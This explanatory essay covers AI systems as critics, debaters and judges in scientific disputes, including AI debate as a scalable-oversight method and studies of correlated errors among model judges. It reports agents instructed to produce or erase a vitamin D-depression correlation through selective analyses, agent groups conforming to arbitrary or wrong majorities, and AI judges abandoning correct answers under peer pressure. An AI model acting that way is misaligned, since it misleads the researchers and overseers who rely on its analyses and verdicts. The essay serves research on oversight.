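An AI system could stand in for an opponent who won't take part. People often avoid discussing their reasoning with someone who disagrees because it is unpleasant or hard to arrange. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments in which 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about future events. They predicted how likely an event was, explained their reasoning to a language model that disagreed, and then predicted again. The conversations improved predictions that had been inaccurate.

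The results for groups are less encouraging. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate did little to help groups use AI advice appropriately when its main role was to challenge the majority. Charlan Nemeth's experiments would lead us to expect this, since everyone in the group knows the AI was told to disagree.

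Another system in the same review relays real dissent. A group member who holds a minority view tells it privately to a conversational AI, which presents it to the others as its own. This might help a doctoral student who doubts a professor's theory and would rather not say so. But the others can't tell that the doubt is sincere, so they may dismiss it as they would any assigned criticism.

An AI advocate could also be convincing enough to win an argument for a false theory. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than championship debaters did, apparently because they could produce so much information so quickly. It is safer to have an AI adversary commit to predictions, and then to settle the dispute by testing them in an experiment.

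### Choosing the most informative experiment

Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish have built a system that works this way and tested it on three theories of how people sort things into categories (*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, April 2026). According to the generalized context model (GCM), people remember individual examples and compare each new item with them. According to RULEX, they use a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. According to SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters and add a new cluster when something surprises them.

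The system works in a loop:

1. Each theory gets an AI agent to represent it. A program called GeCCo, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, turns each theory into one or more working models that predict people's responses.
2. The system calculates where the models' predictions differ most.
3. The agents use a summary of those differences to propose experiments. Proposals that pass a check on their structure go into a pool.
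4. The system picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain.
5. It records each model's predictions and then obtains the results.
6. It updates the probability of each theory by Bayes' rule. The agents interpret the results, criticise one another's theories and may revise their own models, and the loop begins again.

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true, averaged over the results it might have. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is measured in bits:

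**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

where p is the probability of each theory. Two equally probable theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and if one theory is certain the entropy is 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is then:

**EIG = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)**

Suppose theories A and B are equally probable, and each experiment either finds a signal or doesn't.

| | Chance of a signal if A is true | Chance of a signal if B is true | Expected information gain |
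|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 bits |
| Experiment 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.19 bits |
| Experiment 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 bits |

In experiment 2, a signal would raise the probability of A from 50% to 73%, and no signal would lower it to 22%. On average, the result would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.81, an expected gain of 0.19 bits. Experiment 1 is nearly useless because both theories predict a signal, although either camp could claim one as a success.

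Human adversaries could use this step without the rest of the system. If they agreed to run whichever proposal scored highest, neither side could veto the test it feared most. But they would still have to agree on the probabilities, and a side that wanted to avoid an experiment could claim that its theory made no definite prediction about its result.

### How a bias in writing models can look like evidence

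Chandramouli and colleagues tested the system on simulated data, so they knew which theory was true. They generated responses from a model of one theory, checked whether the system could identify that theory, and then did the same for the other two. They also added noise by making between 0% and 40% of the responses random.

Without noise, the system identified the true theory every time. With noise, it still identified GCM perfectly at every level, and SUSTAIN well at all but the highest. But once more than 10% of the responses were random, it could no longer identify RULEX. The margin between RULEX and its main competitor became negative, so the system favoured a false theory.

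Noise makes every experiment less informative. If the outcome of experiment 2 in the table were random 40% of the time, its expected gain would fall from 0.19 to 0.07 bits. Noise should therefore make the system's answers less certain, but it doesn't explain why results worsened so much more for RULEX than for GCM and SUSTAIN. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is biased towards writing models in the style of those two.

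Such a bias matters because the system tests theories only through the programs that an AI wrote for them, and a badly written program can lose even if the theory behind it is true. Suppose people really do use rules and exceptions. A good program for that theory gives each choice they make a probability of 0.7, while the best program for a rival theory gives each a probability of 0.6. After 50 choices, the data favour the true theory by more than 2,000 to 1. But if the AI's program for the true theory is clumsy and gives each choice a probability of only 0.55, the same 50 choices favour the false theory by nearly 80 to 1. More data would strengthen the wrong conclusion, and after 100 choices the odds would be about 6,000 to 1.

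A reader could not tell from those odds that anything was wrong. The calculation correctly shows that one program predicts better than the other. The error is treating the program as the theory. This is the old problem of auxiliary assumptions, except that here an AI made the assumption, possibly without any supporter of the theory looking at it. When the data are clean, the true theory probably predicts so much better than its rivals that even a clumsy version of it predicts best. When the data are noisy, all the programs predict about equally badly, and small differences in how well the AI wrote them can decide the result.

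The remedy is fairly simple, because the system also accepts models written by hand. Each theory's supporters could write their own or correct the AI's. The organisers could also repeat the test with simulated data before collecting real data, and refuse to draw conclusions about any theory that the system can't recover at a realistic level of noise. Participants get bored and press the wrong button, so 10% random responses is not extreme.

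All this evidence comes from simulations in which one of the three theories was true, and nobody can assume that in a real dispute. Chandramouli and colleagues plan to replace the simulated data with a more powerful simulator of human behaviour, and eventually with real people. The simulator would make the loop very fast, but the winning theory might be the one that best describes the simulator rather than people.

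### Running the study and naming a winner

*Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that carried out three studies with human participants from start to finish. The system had to preregister its hypotheses before it received the data. In the study of visual working memory, only two of its five hypotheses were even partly supported. Many of its predictions also failed in the other two studies.

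These failed predictions are some evidence that the system didn't bias its analyses towards the results it expected, since more of its predictions should have come true if it had. This inference assumes that the system expected what it predicted, and the failures don't show that the experiments were well designed. But two camps choosing someone to run a joint study would want this kind of track record, and few human laboratories could offer one.

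Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a blog post by a critic of social psychology, would go further and have AI declare a winner. It complains that adversaries' discussion sections are often indecisive and that the two sides agree only that they need more research. This is often true, but sometimes the indecision is informative. To name a winner between Kahneman and Hertwig, an AI would have had to ignore that the effect appeared or disappeared depending on the filler categories, a pattern neither man expected. It would be more useful to have AI apply a scoring rule that the adversaries wrote down in advance, report the result, and leave them to argue about the rest.

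### Checking the finished work

The best experiment on using AI to check published research is rather old by the standards of the technology. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the 35 AI-led teams, researchers could not read the article or look at the data and code themselves, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

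At seven events between February and November 2024, each team spent up to seven hours on a paper from economics, political science or psychology. The teams tried to reproduce selected results, find errors in the code or data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds). An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
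|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance, but the human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. It isn't surprising that people who couldn't look at the code missed its errors. But the AI-assisted teams could do everything the human-only teams did and had ChatGPT as well, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have passed some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. Participants could also minimise their effort without losing anything, since everyone got co-authorship however well their team did.

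The organisers knew of errors in some of the papers and kept them secret, so they could measure how much the critics missed, which the Red Team Challenge could not do. The average team missed about 85% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed a share around 15 percentage points higher than human-only teams did, but even the human-only teams missed most of the errors. A red team that spends a day on a paper and finds nothing therefore provides only weak evidence that the paper is sound.

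The teams had access to GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), which are far behind current models. ChatGPT could run Python, but the papers' code was in Stata or R, so some of the AI-led teams' trouble had little to do with judging research. Brodeur and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound on what AI can do. They also put the average cost of reproducing a study at ten leading economics journals at about $365. Even an AI that succeeds 37% of the time could be worth running on thousands of papers that no person will ever check.

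More recent models do much better at a related task, reviewing papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 unpublished papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors improve their drafts, and former journal editors thought these reviews were among the best they had seen. In one condition, the model got the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In another, it got a custom prompt and could search the web.

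GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged most of the comparisons, and former editors judged a sample without knowing who wrote which review. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both the AI judge and the former editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI reviews scored better on every measure. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews. Because AI judges sometimes prefer AI writing, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a check.

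This matters a lot because an author who receives a red-team report has to answer every false alarm in it. But the Harvard service asks for constructive advice and discourages reviewers from hunting for a fatal flaw. The model also worked from the manuscript, while the 2024 teams had the data and code, so people might still find more of the errors visible only in those files. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

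Other recent evidence is more mixed. When its developers tested CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool, expert scientists judged individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. Across 78 papers, 95.5% of the tool's criticisms counted as correct, compared with less than 60% for each of two other public tools. This was partly because it made fewer criticisms, about 5 per paper against 11 and 19 for the others. An organiser who wants few false alarms should therefore set up such a tool differently from one who wants to miss nothing.

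Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study from December 2026 by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who gave 1,404 conference submissions to eight AI models. All eight reviews combined left out between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. The human reviewers may have been wrong about some of those, and the comparison gave no credit for problems that only the AI models noticed. Still, an organiser who replaced people with AI would lose some criticisms and gain others. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran a randomised experiment that gave human reviewers AI help on about 20,000 reviews. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), he finds that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need people.

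Researchers could test how well current systems do on the 2024 task by repeating it with an AI agent that can open the files and run Stata and R. They would need papers with errors that nobody has yet made public, because a model's training data may include discussion of the original ones.

### Making AI-generated findings face refutation

Checking a paper's code can show that the authors did what they said, but *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that it can't show that their design could have proved the hypothesis wrong. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this gap becomes dangerous when AI agents do the analysis.

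They start by comparing data analysis with writing software. When an AI agent writes a program, it can run it at once, and each failed test rules out a wrong version. An agent that analyses a medical dataset has no such test. It can try different statistical models and different ways of handling the data, but this mostly produces more plausible explanations. Only new measurements, from experiments designed to distinguish between those explanations, can rule any of them out. Journals also prefer positive results, so easy analysis will produce publishable claims faster than anyone can check them.

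To show how easily AI agents can reach opposite findings from the same data, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017 and 2018. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found essentially no relationship, with a p-value of 0.855.

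The second agent's estimate is less precise than the first agent's but does not contradict it. On the same scale, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which just includes the first agent's estimate. Most people would still read "linked to depression" and "no link to depression" as opposites, and either could have been the main finding in a credible abstract.

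Fa and Culjak want journals to treat AI-assisted findings as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. For studies that only analyse existing data, they propose a "refutation first" standard, which would require authors to publish each claim with their best attempt to refute it. Authors would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose an artefact. They would also submit a package that lets reviewers rerun the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Scientists have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time they would rather have spent on the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with little effort from scientists, it can also try to refute one with little effort, so lack of time no longer excuses authors who skip this work.

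*AIGS* (2024) describes an automated research system with an agent devoted to falsification. The agent searched the record of earlier experiments for the biggest jumps in performance, then tested the supposed cause of each by running the experiment several times with and without it. This is a proper experiment, but it was possible only because the system was studying computer programs.

POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, applies a similar idea to biology. It breaks a hypothesis into a series of statistical tests and turns each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 if there is no real effect. The system can multiply e-values from successive tests and stop at any point. If it accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, it will accept a false one at most 5% of the time. It did about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level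 training in a fraction of the time. But its tests all use existing databases, and the 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. Fa and Culjak cite a case in which POPPER found a significant genetic association in one type of blood cell and wrongly treated this as evidence that a gene was being regulated.

The case for refutation first is strong, but their own demonstration suggests a problem. The second agent was told to make a correlation disappear, and it did. An agent told to break a claim will often find some defensible analysis in which the claim fails, even if the claim is true. Selecting analyses to get a negative result is as misleading as selecting them to get a positive one. If such an analysis counts as a refutation, a company can quickly refute a finding it dislikes about its product.

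An AI agent's attack on a claim needs rules as much as the original analysis does. As in a registered report, the two sides could agree beforehand which checks would count against the claim and how precise a null result would have to be. They could also require the agent to report every analysis it ran, including those the claim survived. Otherwise, a reader who sees only failures can't tell a claim that failed 3 of 200 checks from one that failed 150.

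## Judging whether AI critics are independent and whether people can referee them

An AI critic that reports every analysis it ran can still overlook whatever the original system overlooked. Before relying on the critic, an organiser needs to know whether it makes different mistakes from the system it challenges. Even if it does, whoever judges the dispute needs to be able to tell which side is right.

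### Why five critics can be worth little more than one

Suppose five AI critics review a paper, and each misses 40% of faults. If they miss faults independently, all five will miss a given fault about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

Now suppose that 30% of faults are invisible to all five critics, perhaps because they learned a mistaken assumption from the same textbooks. Each critic also misses about one in seven of the remaining faults, so it still misses 40% overall. But about 30% of faults now get past all five, and adding a hundred more critics of the same kind wouldn't lower that figure.

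| | Independent critics | 30% of faults invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One critic misses a fault | 40% | 40% |
| Two critics both miss it | 16% | 31% |
| Five critics all miss it | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that the paper has a fault after all five find nothing | 1% | 23% |

The last row assumes that half of all such papers have a fault and that the critics raise no false alarms. A single critic that found nothing would already lower the chance of a fault from 50% to 29%, so the other four add very little.

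Testing the critics one at a time wouldn't reveal that their errors are correlated, because each misses 40% of faults either way. To detect the correlation, someone has to compare which faults each critic misses.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

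This also matters when one model judges another. A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A challenger that correctly identifies a mistake in the accepted view will be underrated in the same way if the judge shares that mistake.

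Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much evidence a group of AI judges provides. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. They used a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges:

**equivalent number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated and every judge counts in full. If ρ is 1, the judges always err together and count as one. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two different prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

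The strongest models did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

| Judges, on the same 400 pairs of answers | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
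| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Hiring critics from different companies therefore isn't enough. Adding the weaker open-weight models helped more, because their errors were only weakly related to those of the frontier models. But adding them didn't always make a majority vote more accurate. On these pairs, a majority of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A red team doesn't have to vote, because one critic can report a fault and someone can then check it. A weak critic with unusual blind spots may therefore be more useful on a red team than on a jury, though the red team will also raise more false alarms.

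Some of the overlap among the frontier models may come from mistakes in the labels, so the figure of 0.56 may be too high. A judge that agrees with the labels 92% of the time disagrees on about 32 of 400 pairs. If a dozen of those labels are wrong, three judges that answer those pairs correctly will appear to share a dozen errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed their result for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges erred so often that a few bad labels would affect their result less than they would affect the frontier models'.

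Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the errors that the other grader made with confidence. The shared errors could come from similar training, from reading the grading rules too literally or from a tendency to avoid top grades, but the data don't show which.

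### AI agents that follow the majority

Models that start out with different answers can still lose their independence when they see one another's answers. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

Each agent in a group began with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. At each step, one agent saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose option A closely followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

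**P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]**

Here m is the share of agents that favour A minus the share that favour B, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. If it is 0, the agent chooses at random. Suppose 60% of the group favours A, so m is 0.2. With a majority force of 1, an agent picks A about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split. With a force of 3.75, which fits the behaviour of GPT-4 Turbo, it picks A 82% of the time, so a small lead soon becomes unanimity.

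The force weakened as groups grew. Agents running Llama 3 70B could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, and those running GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. All these models are now old.

Following the majority does no harm when the options are meaningless, and ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* notes that the experiment didn't test whether agents can resist a majority that is wrong. A follow-up came closer by using opinions on which the models had a preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels whatever their initial split. On whether to classify people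 by self-identified gender or by biological sex, groups that began evenly split always settled on self-identification, but when 90% of the agents began in favor of biological sex, virtually every group settled on that instead. For Gemma, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a large enough initial majority can keep a group from the opinion it would otherwise reach.

A group can also keep an opinion after the agents that introduced it are gone. On the gender question, the researchers expanded a group of 50 with 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and the group kept that opinion even after those 35 were removed. If an AI-produced consensus formed this way, the number of agents that now share it would mostly reflect what the first few happened to say.

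Testing agents one at a time won't predict how they behave as a group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game where agents try to agree on a word. Groups sometimes settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. For one model and pair of words, this happened only in groups of six or more.

Larger models resist peer pressure better on questions with a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed models among seven peers. When all the peers gave a wrong answer, small models adopted it 28% of the time, medium-sized models 10% and large ones 7%. One ally made large models conform less, but smaller models mostly held out only once the wrong answer had nearly lost its majority.

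This can be reconciled with De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's finding that more capable models follow the majority more. When nothing else distinguishes two options, the majority's choice is the only information an agent has, whereas a large model that knows the answer can ignore its peers. Disputed scientific questions fall between these cases, and *Silent Dissent* (2026) cites evidence that models conform more when they are uncertain.

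*Silent Dissent* also examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority, and found that they still represented their original premise. The final answers can therefore hide initial disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains that discussion can correct a wrong majority if the members who are right persuade the others. To do that, they have to voice their disagreement, so an organiser should record each critic's findings before that critic sees anyone else's.

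### Telling a critic to be hostile

In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) tested a possible fix for these problems, instructing an AI critic to attack. They used a system called SCALAR, in which one model, the actor, attempts a physics problem. A critic comments and the actor revises its solution, for up to four rounds. A third model scores each attempt against a reference solution.

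The researchers used three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory and ran the procedure 2,700 times. They told the critic to be adversarial, strict, lenient or pedagogical (asking guiding questions), or gave it no instruction about tone. Answers were consistently better after multiple rounds of feedback than on the first attempt. When DeepSeek-R1 70B played both actor and critic, its average score rose from 67 to 81 out of 100. An adversarial tone was not measurably better than the other tones in any pairing of actor and critic.

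Tone made no reliable difference when DeepSeek's 70B model was the critic, whether the actor was the same model or a smaller DeepSeek one. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored higher on average when the stronger Sonnet 4.6 gave it constructive rather than harsh feedback, but tone had no significant effect on how often Haiku solved the problem.

Niarchos and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap in strength between Haiku and Sonnet. That explanation is shaky, because the smaller DeepSeek model also had a stronger critic and didn't respond to tone in the same way. The experiment also can't show whether mixing model families helps, since Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company. The critics could see the reference solution, so their task was closer to tutoring than to searching for an unknown fault. Still, the result fits what psychologists have found about assigned devil's advocates,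 because telling a critic to disagree doesn't give it new knowledge.

### What people add to a discussion

*Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) compared discussions among people, among AI models and between the two. Participants answered multiple-choice medical questions alone, discussed them in writing and answered again. The human participants were medical students in their clinical years. The AI-only groups used GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, while the mixed pairs used the older GPT-4 Turbo.

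The researchers also calculated a "diversity gain", which is how much a group could improve if its members knew, from their confidence alone, exactly when to adopt a partner's answer. It is high when one member tends to be unsure about the questions that another gets right.

| Group | Best member before discussion | The same member afterwards | Diversity gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | 78.7% | 77.7% | 0.3 |
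| Three AI models | 82.5% | 78.5% | 0.7 |
| Three people | 80.3% | 85.3% | 3.6 |
| One person and one AI model | 76.7% | 82.6% | 7.3 |

People who answered the questions twice without any discussion didn't improve, so the human groups' gains didn't come from practice.

Only the best members of the AI-only groups became less accurate, although Sheffer and colleagues describe the groups as a whole that way. In the groups of three, the weakest model's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.0%, and the average of all three rose too. The models converged on an accuracy slightly below that of the best one, which is still a failure for someone who wants to improve on the best available AI answer.

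The comparison with mixed pairs is less well controlled, because those pairs used a weaker model and the students chose which questions to discuss, so they could pick the ones they were unsure about. But GPT-4 Turbo improved even though its partners were usually much less accurate. A critic can apparently help a system that is more accurate than the critic, provided that the critic has different knowledge.

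### Debate and consultancy

An independent critic is of little use if nobody can tell when it is right. In AI debate, one attempt to solve this problem, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker AI system decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

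Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Adding a challenger would turn the exchange into a debate.

In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges do worse than they do with debate. When the consultants were human experts, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Comparing debate with consultants who are assigned their answers may overstate the benefit of debate, because in practice an AI adviser would normally argue for the answer it had reached itself.

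### Judges who have already made up their minds

A judge in a real scientific dispute usually has an opinion beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. The participants judged factual claims after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or one. In the COVID-19 experiment, according to the preprint, they couldn't consult the underlying scientific articles.

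Judges were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two topics. Those with mainstream views gained the most, up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges who had started out wrong gained 4.7%. Overall, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges were right 69.8% of the time by default and 78.5% with human-like personas.

The difference between mainstream and sceptical judges is bad news for anyone challenging a mistaken consensus. The mainstream view was accurate on these topics, so the judges who gained most were those who already leaned towards the right answer. If the consensus is wrong, most judges will start out on the wrong side, as the sceptics did in this study.

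Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 people they recruited began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

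Debate clearly moved people toward the right answer, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A journal wouldn't want to base a decision on one such judge. Confidence gave some indication of who was right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read a debate, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the judgements. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time.

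Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate did not help, unlike discussion among the medical students. This is probably because the students had years of training to draw on, while non-experts who have just read the same debate have little to teach each other.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the researchers used prompts to give models true or false beliefs, debate helped some models but not others. However, a model that keeps a belief it was given may just be following instructions.

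AI judges on panels also conformed to the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured correct answers.

### When debate fails to help

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debate with very weak judges. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got about 20% right on their own. After a debate they got 49.2% right, about what they would have got by choosing between the two answers at random.

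The researchers' alternative, disagreement resolution, lets each model switch to the other's answer instead of defending a fixed side. The two models look for the premise or step on which they disagree. If they reach agreement, the judge checks the result. If they still disagree after five turns, the judge decides. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 57.0% when the two models gave separate advice.

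The judge contributed little to this improvement. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, including almost every time it was wrong. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have given 64.6%, though an organiser might not know which model that was. The method also assumes both models are trying to find the truth. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

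Identifying the crux still seems useful, and human adversaries do something similar when they plan a joint study. But if the challenger may concede before the judge has seen the argument, the judge has little protection against an error both sides share.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most specific account of when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model also acted as a critic who, unlike a devil's advocate, was free to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing from the proposer alone in three of five pairings, and made no difference in the other two.

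In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. A review of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B as judge found that it had checked independently in 67 to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31% when there was one. The AI-assisted teams that found fewer major errors than people working without AI may also have done less checking of their own.

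Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so Elasky and colleagues can't say which matters more. But their explanation fits the failure in Jiang's experiment, where the judges were probably too weak to check an expert's argument. It also helps explain some older successes, in which the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, so debate gave the judge new evidence. When the judge could read the passage, much of the advantage disappeared.

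Debate should therefore work best when the dispute comes down to something the judge can look up, run or calculate, such as whether a program contains a bug. A claim that a whole field has measured the wrong thing is a poor candidate unless the challenger can break it into smaller claims that the judge can check. More rounds of argument probably won't help, since a single critique did as well as a full debate with rebuttals in the successful pairings.

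### Checks to run beforehand

An organiser who plants errors in papers to test critics should record which errors each critic misses, not only how many. Suppose there are 100 planted errors and two critics miss 40 each. If their misses are independent, they should have about 16 in common, and chance would rarely push that overlap above 21. If neither critic can detect 30% of the errors, and they miss the others independently, the overlap will be about 31. The organiser can then replace one critic with whichever candidate catches the most errors that the remaining critic misses, even if that candidate has a lower overall score.

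The original AI system should take the same test. Two critics may have different blind spots, but neither is much use as a challenger if it misses the errors that the original system tends to make. Some of the papers should contain no planted errors, because otherwise a critic that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

Planted errors include only the kinds that whoever plants them can think of. If an AI model writes them, it may leave out the kinds that AI models don't notice. Real errors discovered after the models' training ended are a better test, though there are fewer of them.

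To make the critics' errors less alike, organisers can mix model families, but the results for GPT, Claude and Grok suggest that they should also include weaker models and people. Different data may matter as much as different models. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark trained small neural networks on physics problems. With simple data, networks that differed only in their random starting points learned different but equally valid theories. As the data became more varied, the networks converged on one theory. This is reassuring if the data are sound, but if the data share a flaw, the networks may well all learn it. One critic could therefore work from the raw measurements without reading the published interpretation, while another looks for evidence from a different instrument or laboratory.

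The judges need testing too. An organiser can give them practice disputes with known answers, record their opinions beforehand, and see how often they move towards the right answer. Some of the disputes should be ones where the accepted view turned out to be wrong, because otherwise a judge who always sides with the consensus would do very well.

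## Setting up a formal challenge to a conclusion reached by AI

A challenger who has found an independent critic and a competent judge still needs a venue for the dispute. As of December 2026, no institution appears to run a standing procedure for contesting conclusions reached by AI systems. Most of the parts of such a procedure already exist, and which ones a challenger needs depends on what would settle the claim.

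### What would settle the claim

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs establish that, as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

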